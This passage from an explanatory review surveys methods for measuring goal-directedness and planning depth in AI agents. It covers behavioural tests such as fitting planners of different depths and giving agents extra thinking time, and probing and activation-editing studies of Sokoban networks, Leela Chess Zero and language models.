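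If we widen the range of devices to include every one that a computer program can describe, and give a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ (a Solomonoff prior), the odds for an agent have a fixed upper limit, however long we watch it. This is because some of these programs contain a planner that turns a goal into moves. Every agent can therefore also be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the length of the planner.

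A speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run, weakens this effect. But it can make everything look like an agent, because it penalises only devices for the computing time that planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by reducing the weight of a goal from $2^{-\ell}$ to $2^{-2\ell}$. They accept that the result depends on the observer, and call it a subjective probability.

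*Discovering Agents* (2022) raises two further objections. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its policy is already too short for any goal to describe it more briefly. The method also considers only what the system actually does, but what it would have done in other circumstances might distinguish a goal from a reflex.

### Comparing ways of generating policies

Xu and Rivera don't list devices and goals by hand. Their score, the ratio of a policy's probabilities under two sampling methods, can use any two of these three:

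- uniform policy sampling, which picks a random action for each state
- uniform reward sampling, which gives every transition between states a random reward from −1 to 1 and then finds a near-optimal policy
- uniform sparsity sampling, which does the same but gives only some of the transitions a reward.

For example, suppose a mouse lives in two squares, A and B, and can either stay or cross over at each step. It has four policies, so each has probability 1/4 under uniform policy sampling. If each square has a random reward, the best policy is always to go to the better square and stay there. "Go to A and stay" and "go to B and stay" therefore each have probability 1/2 under reward sampling, which gives a ratio of 2. "Always cross over" and "always stay" are never optimal, so their ratio is 0.

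In larger environments there are too many reward functions to check, and a tiny change in one reward can change the best policy. The classifier avoids this calculation. If it was trained on equal numbers of policies from two methods and correctly estimates the probability $p$ that a policy came from the first, Bayes' rule gives the ratio as $p/(1-p)$. For "go to A and stay", $p$ is 2/3, so the ratio is again 2.

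The 10,000 small MDPs were deterministic, and every state had an action that left the agent where it was. Xu and Rivera computed optimal policies for sparse rewards in half of them and used random policies in the other half. The most useful clue to tell the two kinds of policy apart was how often the agent stayed put, followed by how many other states it could reach directly from those it visited, and then how long it took to settle into a loop. Optimal policies stayed put less and visited states that led directly to more others. Combining the clues raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a neural network did little better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

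Xu and Rivera connect these clues with power-seeking, because an agent that keeps its options open can reach rewards in more places. But the clues depend heavily on the environment. In *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) also tried MDPs with random transition probabilities. They drew 10,000 reward functions, and no optimal policy came up more than three times. Ten states and four actions allow about a million policies, so random policies would repeat about as rarely. In such an environment the ratio is close to 1 for nearly every policy, so even a perfect classifier could hardly tell optimal policies from random ones.

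The classifiers also failed to distinguish sparse rewards from rewards on every transition. This may be because the sparse rewards covered half of the transitions on average.

A more basic weakness of the comparison with random policies is that uniform sampling gives every policy the same probability, so a simple reflex is treated as no more likely than a complicated policy. The device mixture in Orseau and colleagues gives regular behaviour a higher probability, which makes it a much stronger alternative to a goal-based explanation.

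### What the classifier detects

Xu and Rivera also tried their method on Taxi, a game in OpenAI's Gym collection where a taxi picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. They trained 50 agents with rewards in 1% of the game's 500 states and 50 with rewards in all of them. Classifiers could learn to tell the two groups apart, but giving sensible ratings to policies produced in other ways was a harder test.

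Xu and Rivera took policies trained on the taxi game's normal reward and changed 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers' ratings of goal-directedness should have fallen, but they stayed roughly the same. Swapping the actions in pairs (north with south, east with west, picking up with dropping off) made no difference either. A taxi with its actions swapped can hardly be pursuing the same goal as before, but it stays put about as often. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring something like how often the taxi stays put, rather than goal-directedness.

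In another test, Xu and Rivera replaced about half of the actions that left the taxi in place with actions that moved it. This made the classifiers even more confident that the policies came from reward sampling. Policies produced by a search algorithm, which plans ahead explicitly, got roughly the same ratings as the policies that guided the search, and sometimes lower ones. Xu and Rivera call the Taxi results inconclusive.

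*Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, an earlier write-up of the Taxi work, was more optimistic and took the ratings to match intuition. But its ratings started to fall after about 10,000 episodes of training, even though nothing suggests that longer training made the agents less goal-directed. The write-up also warns that a classifier could learn the quirks of the training process.

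The evidence so far suggests that the classifier detects how policies were generated, which is what its training labels record. It would also detect goals if training on rewards reliably produced goal-directed agents, but whether it does is part of what an evaluator wants to find out. Xu and Rivera recognise this circularity and say that they lack a good independent standard to check against. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such approaches start from examples of goal-directed systems and hope that the classifier will generalise from them. In Taxi, Xu and Rivera's classifier mostly failed to generalise.

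### Can every policy have a goal?

Both methods limit the goals they consider, and a theorem shows why they have to. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows exactly how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist may invent an environment that the system believes it is in and a success signal that it pursues. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

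The triviality problem arises again here, because every deterministic policy is provably the only optimal policy for some invented environment. The proof uses an environment where the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. A stochastic policy can't be the only optimal one, because if it is optimal, the deterministic policies it mixes do equally well.

McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem" and a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. The balloon experiment used the real grid and only four goals, and tested which description predicted better. The theorem doesn't refute that experiment, but it means that the result depends on those restrictions as well as on the behaviour. McGregor and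 colleagues also concede that their framework can't yet be used to distinguish useful attributions from silly ones, and they doubt that "it believes it must do exactly what it does" would often help to explain a real agent.

Acting randomly can help an agent with limited memory reach its goal. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits or always drives on, he never succeeds. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do. Random behaviour therefore doesn't always mean that an agent lacks a goal.

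Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look at internal states as well as behaviour. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state directly and has to infer it. Their test uses an interpretation map, which assigns a belief about the hidden state to each internal state of the system. Under that interpretation, the system counts as an agent if its new internal state after each input corresponds to the belief that Bayes' rule requires, and its action is always optimal given its current belief.

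Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher. If the number is 0 and the machine receives input 1, the number becomes 0.25, which is the value Bayes' rule gives in the decision problem they chose.

This test is stricter than fitting a goal to behaviour, because the beliefs have to change correctly at every step. It is also hard to apply to trained networks, because the evaluator must know how the internal states work and a system whose beliefs are only approximately right fails. Passing doesn't show that the beliefs are true, since the test doesn't compare them with the real environment. A machine may also pass under several interpretations, and *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*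 (2025) attributes the choice between them to the observer, not the system.

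## Estimating planning depth from behaviour

A goal may predict a mouse's moves better than any reflex does without showing how the mouse chooses them. The mouse may work out the whole route to the cheese before it sets off, or it may compare only the neighbouring squares and rely on stored values for the rest. These two methods differ in planning depth, which is the number of steps ahead the mouse considers.

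Planning depth differs from patience. A discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards, but a large enough one can still affect the agent's choice, whereas a depth limit excludes every reward beyond it. A long task doesn't necessarily require deep planning. In a straight corridor of a hundred squares, a mouse that looks one square ahead and always moves closer to the cheese does as well as one that plans all hundred moves.

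Skill is also a poor guide to planning depth. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes agents that learned with the help of a search through possible futures. Limiting that search to two steps still gave reasonable performance, even in the board game Go. Planning further ahead can also reduce performance. In *HaM-World* (2026), when a trained agent planned 20 steps ahead instead of its usual six, with nothing else changed, its return fell by between 9% and 86% on three of four tasks. One likely reason is that predictions become less reliable further into the future.

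### Fitting planners of different depths

One way to estimate planning depth is to build several planners that share a goal and differ only in how far they search. One searches one step ahead, another two, and so on. Each planner assigns a probability to every move the agent made, and multiplying these probabilities gives the planner's likelihood. The estimate is the search depth of the planner with the highest likelihood.

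Suppose every choice has two options and each planner picks the option it prefers with probability 0.9. The two-step and three-step planners prefer different options in ten choices, and the agent picks the three-step planner's preferred option in eight of them. The odds in favour of three steps are then 9⁸ to 9², or about 530,000 to 1. Choices on which the planners agree don't change the odds, so the evaluator needs problems where looking one step further changes the best move.

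Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people puzzles that required different planning depths. Players traced a path through a grid on their phones to collect all the gems without crossing the same point twice. Heading for the nearest gem each time solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, where players had to plan up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared the paths of 65 players, up to the first time they backtracked, with those of planners of depth 1 to 8. The best-fitting planner was generally the one with the minimum depth the puzzle required.

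An estimate of planning depth depends on the task. If an evaluator uses only problems that require two steps, an agent that can plan eight steps ahead may appear to plan only two. The number of gems in a puzzle did not determine the depth it required, since some puzzles with eight gems required a depth of only one.

### Four-in-a-row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough study of this kind in humans. Participants played a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search them all.

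Their model of a player scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It then searches by repeatedly following the most promising line of play, adding the possible next moves, scoring the resulting positions, and passing the scores back on the assumption that each side picks its best move. It ignores moves that look bad and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do.

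The researchers fitted the size of the search tree and other parameters to each player's moves instead of fixing the depth in advance. They defined depth as the length of the best line of play in the resulting tree. In games among 40 people, the fitted model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves not used for fitting, far more than random guessing would. Comparisons with 22 alternative models showed that search was essential to predicting people's choices.

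Thirty other people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated depth was greater when they had more time, which suggests that the estimate tracks how much they were computing. But they played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

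The absolute depth estimates are less certain. The model gave depths of 4 to 6 moves, more than players reported and some earlier studies found. One reason is that the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop earlier, the estimates fell, and they could not determine the right stopping point from the moves alone. Estimated depth still increased with practice across a range of stopping points, so comparisons between players are safer than the estimate for any one player.

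An agent can also find the same move either by searching deeper or by evaluating positions better. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. An agent that evaluated every position perfectly would play optimally by looking one move ahead. If the evaluator's planners score positions less accurately than the agent does, matching its moves may take extra depth, which would make the estimate too high. Van Opheusden and colleagues checked that their method did not confuse depth with the importance players gave to the patterns in the model, but they could not rule out that people use patterns the model leaves out.

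### Trained agents

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, adapted the four-in-a-row method to language models. They used models that write out their reasoning before they move, such as DeepSeek-R1, and had another language model convert this reasoning into search trees, so they did not have to infer the trees from the moves. The deepest line in a tree averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 moves, depending on the model.

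They then compared several rules for turning a tree into a move. A full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of all the lines and passes the scores back. A myopic rule scores only the position right after each candidate move. The myopic rule predicted every language model's moves better. On turns where exactly one of these two rules was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. A third rule could give deeper positions any weight from 0 to 1, and the best-fitting weight was close to 0.

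An experiment on three of the models supported this. Deleting all the text about the chosen move changed the model's decision in 32% to 60% of turns. When Chen and colleagues put back only the text about the move and its immediate consequences, the decision changed in only 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Putting back the deeper analysis as well made little further difference. An evaluator who measured depth from the written reasoning would have overestimated the planning depth that affected the decisions.

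The result doesn't mean that the models ignored the future, since even the myopic rule counts an opponent's three in a row as a danger, and it is dangerous only because of what the opponent can do next. The comparison with people is also loose, because the human trees were inferred from moves, while the models' trees came from text, which would leave out any lookahead the models did not write down.

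Some reinforcement-learning agents search in a way that researchers can observe directly. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) built an agent that typically takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned world model before each real one. At each imaginary step, it chooses to continue the current line or restart from the present. An evaluator could fit planners of different depths to this agent's real moves and compare the estimated depth with the recorded search. This would be a useful check on the method, although the language models show that an agent may not use everything it explores.

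### A depth limit or a discount factor?

An evaluator can easily mistake discounting for a depth limit. For example, an agent repeatedly chooses between 1 point now, at step 1, and 3 points at step *k*. It waits for the 3 points when *k* is 2 or 3, but takes the 1 point when *k* is 4.

A depth limit of 3 explains this, because the agent doesn't see a reward at step 4. But so does a discount factor of 0.65, which makes the later reward worth $3\times0.65^{k-1}$ now:

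| Step of the later reward | Value of 3 points | Value of 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.95 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 8.2 |

Any discount factor between about 0.58 and 0.69 makes the 3 points worth more than 1 at steps 2 and 3 and less than 1 at step 4, which matches the choices. More choices of the same kind would therefore not settle the matter.

Raising the later payoff to 30 points distinguishes the two agents. At step 4 that payoff is worth 8.2 points to the discounting agent, which now waits for it. The depth-limited agent still takes the 1 point, because the later payoff is beyond its planning depth and so its size has no effect on the choice.

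The evaluator must check that the agent prefers the larger payoff, for example by letting it choose between 3 points and 30 points, both available immediately. The evaluator must also consider that different combinations of a reward function and a way of planning can produce the same behaviour, as Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*.

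The evaluator should also look at the agent's first choice after the change. Many depth-limited agents, including the planners that Kim and colleagues fitted to people's behaviour, add up rewards over a fixed number of steps and use a learned estimate for the rest. With practice, such an agent could learn that waiting leads to something good and switch as well, without searching any further.

Kim and colleagues also let the mix of depths vary with the situation. In a simulated road-crossing task, their model predicted 64.7% of people's actions in new episodes, compared with 54.9% for a standard model that plans over the full future. The models differed in other ways, so depth may not explain all of the improvement. If depth does vary from moment to moment, a single depth estimate for an agent is only an average.

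### Extra thinking time

Another way to test for planning is to give an agent more time before its first move. This requires no model of how the agent searches. The idea comes from Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, who proposed three behavioural criteria for an agent that plans:

- it copes with new situations, even when there are too many possible ones to memorise
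- it learns from relatively little data
- it does better when it has more time to think.

They tested these criteria mainly in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Their agent was a model-free recurrent network with no built-in search. It carried an internal state from one step to the next, so it could keep computing while nothing happened in the game. The main version, DRC(3,3), had three layers that each ran three times per step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set.

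Guez and colleagues built a harder test from "medium" levels, which a smaller network had failed to solve in ten attempts with its memory wiped at every step. Making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each medium level improved their performance by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve, so waiting does not help every network with a memory.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the same kind of network again and compared it with a ResNet, a network that has no memory between moves. These are the shares of new levels each one solved without extra thinking time:

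| Training steps | DRC, easiest levels | DRC, medium levels | ResNet, easiest levels | ResNet, medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 87.8% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 97.9% | 59.4% |

Six thinking steps raised the recurrent network's success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, while more than 16 steps brought a slight drop. The extra time mainly prevented greedy mistakes. Some levels were solved only when the agent had six thinking steps. Without those steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

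Early in a level, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of these circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore seem to give the agent time to think, and the 4.7% probably understates how much it relies on this time.

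The benefit of extra time also changes during training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. On medium levels, it slowly declined after about 200 million steps, even though the agent kept solving more of those levels. A smaller benefit may mean that an agent has learned when to pause for extra computation, rather than that it plans less.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, followed the early part of this process. They saved a copy of their agent after every million steps, up to 50 million, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved when made to stand still for the first five steps. The more accurately the researchers could read a copy's future moves from its internal state, the more that copy gained from the wait.

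None of these results gives a depth in steps. Thinking time also does not seem to convert into an amount of search as measured by A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest solution. A\* repeatedly explores the position with the lowest sum of moves already made and estimated moves still needed, and the number of positions it expands measures how much it has to search to solve a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found no correlation between this number and the thinking time the network needed, although levels with longer shortest solutions tended to need more thinking time. The network may search with different rules of thumb, or it may gradually improve a single plan without comparing alternatives.

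A lack of benefit from extra time is also hard to interpret, because an agent could plan more deeply without performing better, as the four-in-a-row players did.

### Habits that look like planning

On familiar problems, an agent can act as if it planned deeply even when it doesn't look ahead at all. Suppose a model-free mouse runs the same maze thousands of times. At first only the last move before the cheese gets a high value. The move before it then gets a high value because it leads to a valuable square, and so on back to the start. Eventually the mouse turns left at the entrance because of cheese 30 moves away, but it only has to look up a stored value. If an evaluator compares the mouse with planners that lack these stored values, a planning depth of 30 may fit its behaviour best.

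Real planning can also produce this kind of habit. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes decision-time planning, done while the agent chooses an action, from background planning, which improves its policy between encounters with the environment. After enough background planning, the agent may need no search when it acts. Guez and colleagues ask whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should count as planning, and they judge agents by behaviour so as not to exclude it. Whether the mouse plans as it acts or relies on earlier planning hardly matters for predicting what it does in its usual maze, but it does matter if someone moves a wall, because the stored values are then wrong.

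New problems prevent an agent from relying on memorised solutions, and small training sets limit how many solutions it can memorise. When Guez and colleagues trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For DRC(1,1), a smaller network with one layer that runs once per step, the gap was 33.5 points. Levels with seven boxes instead of four reduced the larger network's performance by 3.5% and the smaller one's by 18.5%. Chen and colleagues chose four-in-a-row because language models have probably seen far more chess and Go in training.

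Success on new problems doesn't prove that an agent plans when it acts. The ResNet solved 97.9% of new levels in the easiest set, although it can't carry a plan from one move to the next. It may do some lookahead within a single move, or it may have learned general rules, such as not pushing boxes into corners.

The criteria can also give conflicting results. Taufeeque and colleagues found that DRC(1,1) gained about as much from thinking time as the larger network did, but it generalised poorly from 10,000 levels. An evaluator who used only one of these tests could judge the two networks similar or very different, depending on the test.

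## Looking for plans inside the network

Behaviour may not show whether an agent works out its route as it acts or relies on stored values, so some researchers look for the route inside the network. When a neural network processes an observation, its units produce numbers called activations. If the network has a plan, its activations should contain information about moves the agent has not made yet, and changing that information should change the moves.

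Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To test for this, they first train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the agent's future moves from its activations. They then watch how the decoded plan develops, and finally they alter it to see whether the agent follows the altered version.

### Why decoding is not enough

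If a mouse always takes the same path through a familiar maze, its position determines all its later moves. A probe that reads only the mouse's position could then learn to predict the next 30 moves, even if the mouse chooses each one by reflex.

Researchers therefore compare the probe with controls. They can train the same kind of probe on the raw observation or on an untrained network, or guess the most common moves. If a control does as well, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that training gave the network a plan. A probe that beats every control shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

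To test whether the network uses a plan that a probe has decoded, researchers edit the activations so that the probe decodes a different plan. These edits need controls too, because any large disturbance can change behaviour. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares its edits with no edit, random edits and edits towards the wrong target. It also requires an edit to produce the intended chain of events, which is harder than changing the probe's output immediately after the edit.

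### The Sokoban agent's plan

Bush and colleagues studied a DRC(3,3) network, the model-free Sokoban agent that benefits from extra thinking time. Each of its three layers keeps the layout of the board, with 32 activations for every square. They guessed that the agent plans square by square, and probed for two concepts:

- agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, or "never" if it won't
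- box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, or "never".

"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could score well on plain accuracy by always giving it. Bush and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most examples of a class and is usually right when it reports one. Averaging their F1 scores over the five classes (four directions and "never") gives these results for the second layer:

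| Concept | Area the probe reads | Trained network | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 by 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3 by 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |

When a probe reads the network's activations, adding the neighbouring squares hardly helps, which suggests that the network stores information about each square's future at that square. The raw board is a fairly weak control, since a probe that reads one square gets no information about walls and targets elsewhere. An untrained network is a stronger control, because its layers already mix information from different squares.

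Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of moves, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes for the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than the baseline, even though they took a whole layer as input. The agent seems to store its plan as directions tied to locations on the map rather than as a sequence of moves.

The decoded arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In hand-made levels, they grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often along several paths at once. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down into a corridor on the shortest route to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind it to push it further. Within a few internal steps, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked.

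Such examples are easy to cherry-pick, so averages are better evidence. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 internal steps (three per move). On average, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour better as these steps progressed.

For the final test, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to point the agent, or a box, towards the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels, with random edits of similar size as a control.

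| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edits | Box's route | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are strong evidence that the agent uses the plan, because the edits made it take a route it would normally reject. They also show that decoding accuracy is a poor guide to how much a layer influences the agent's behavior. Box pushes are about equally easy to decode from the first and third layers (average F1 of 0.87 in both), but edits to the third layer worked far more often.

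### Which activations carry the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They then measured how often editing what a probe reads changed the agent's action to match:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
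| Direction of agent moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, so it is a generous measure. Taufeeque and colleagues added it because edits often failed when they would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end.

The probe for the next box is fairly accurate, but editing the activations it reads rarely changes what the agent does. Either the network doesn't use this information, or the edit missed the activations it does use. Later work suggests the second explanation is right for the agent's own moves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels of the same network by hand. A channel holds one number for each square. In 59 of them, which they call path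 channels, a high number generally means that the agent or a box will move off that square in a particular direction.

Directly editing the channels for agent moves had the intended effect 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits using the probe. The figures for box moves were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. The probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so a failed edit is weak evidence that a network has no plan.

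Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, cut it by 41.3%, while doing it to the 37 non-path channels cut it by 10.5%.

The follow-up also explains much of how the network builds its plan. Some filters extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. The earlier study had found no mechanism for choosing between plans, and the follow-up partly fills that gap.

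The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, but the numbers in the path channels don't reflect a path's length. Instead, paths compete within the network, and short ones tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner. An evaluator who fitted a reward function to the agent's behaviour would find a preference for short routes and miss this mechanism.

Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. also found evidence of a plan in a ResNet, which would have to rebuild the plan before every move.

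### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which picks a move from a single evaluation of the board. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In their numbering, the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

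Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the correct move became less likely, that square held information the network needed. To avoid detecting simple pattern recognition, they chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.

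The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 13%. Among squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, patching the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into 37%.

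Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

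In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still higher than for an untrained network. Patching the fifth move's square had an effect that ranged from strong to almost none, depending on which moves landed on the same squares. Probes could also decode the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect of its own.

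Cruz also used puzzles in which two lines of play were about equally good. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that the network weighs alternatives. Cruz does not claim to have ruled out sophisticated pattern matching.

Even a plan that influences the output may not decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an earlier layer picked the correct move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since a probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. In 97% of the 8,648 puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was also higher for the correct move.

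The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and Leela tended to play a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues edited a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that it had missed before and missed 129 that it had solved before. A learned preference for safe play therefore seems to override much of what the look-ahead finds.

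### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues also probed GPT-OSS-20B, their grid-world agent. The model receives the grid as text and writes out its reasoning before each move, so they read its activations just before and just after this reasoning.

The researchers first decoded a map by training probes to predict what each square contains. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural-network probe got 75.7% of squares right, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The maps usually marked the goal and the agent in roughly the right places, but spread each over several squares and showed walls poorly.

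The blur may explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be luck, because in an open grid two of the four moves are often equally good.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5% using those from after it. The later activations gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, and the earlier ones for longer sequences. Accuracy in decoding the maps also fell after the reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the information in the activations from the wider layout towards the next action. The model may also have less need to keep a long plan in its activations once it has written one down.

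The best probe correctly predicted all of the first five moves in 7.3% of cases, compared with an expected 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because routes often repeat a direction. A probe that detected only that the goal was far to the right could predict "right" five times and sometimes be correct.

Arghal and colleagues also patched a single layer at the positions where their probes had read the activations, but the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the patch covered every layer at once and was applied either at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. The probes can partly decode the plan, but these experiments don't show that the model uses what the probes read.

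### From a decoded plan to a depth

One way to get a planning depth from such results is to find the last future step that passes two tests: a probe predicts it better than the best control does, and editing the network's representation of it changes behaviour more than a random edit does. The figures below are invented to illustrate this for a mouse.

| Steps ahead | Probe accuracy | Best control | Effect of edit | Effect of random edit |
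|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 85% | 38% | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 36% | 45% | 10% |
| 4 | 55% | 35% | 11% | 10% |
| 5 | 45% | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 35% | 35% | 10% | 10% |

If differences of about a point are noise, the plan can be decoded five steps ahead but affects behaviour only up to three steps ahead, so the mouse's planning depth is 3.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict later tokens in ordinary text from the activations of three language models. Accuracy fell with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is. The choice of control matters because the same probes would have appeared to predict further ahead if compared with uniform random guessing.

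*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets a stricter test, counting a representation of a future word as a plan only if it also causes the model to write the words that lead up to that word. The paper cites an experiment on rhyming couplets in which editing the planned rhyme changed both the rhyme the model wrote and the words before it. For the mouse, editing the planned fifth move would have to change the earlier moves that make it possible. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that information about the future may simply help with the current prediction, and that the effects of editing a planned rhyme depend on the model and on where researchers make the edit.

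The Sokoban results do not yet establish a reliable planning depth. The figure of 50 steps comes from decoding, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited the plan for the square where the agent or box currently stood and measured the next action. Bush and colleagues redirected whole routes, but they repeated part of the edit at every step. In chess, the evidence extends to the seventh move for some puzzles, but the opponent's moves in between fail the second test. An evaluator has to decide whether to stop counting moves at such a gap.

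A low depth may also mean that the researcher looked for the wrong thing. If Bush and colleagues had probed only for the action the agent would take a given number of steps later, they would have found little sign of a plan. A high depth may apply only to the problems tested. Jenner and colleagues, for example, deliberately chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead. An evaluator should report how often the agent's moves follow its plan as well as how far ahead the plan goes, because Leela sometimes overrides a correct line it has found.

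## Measuring whether an agent keeps to its goal

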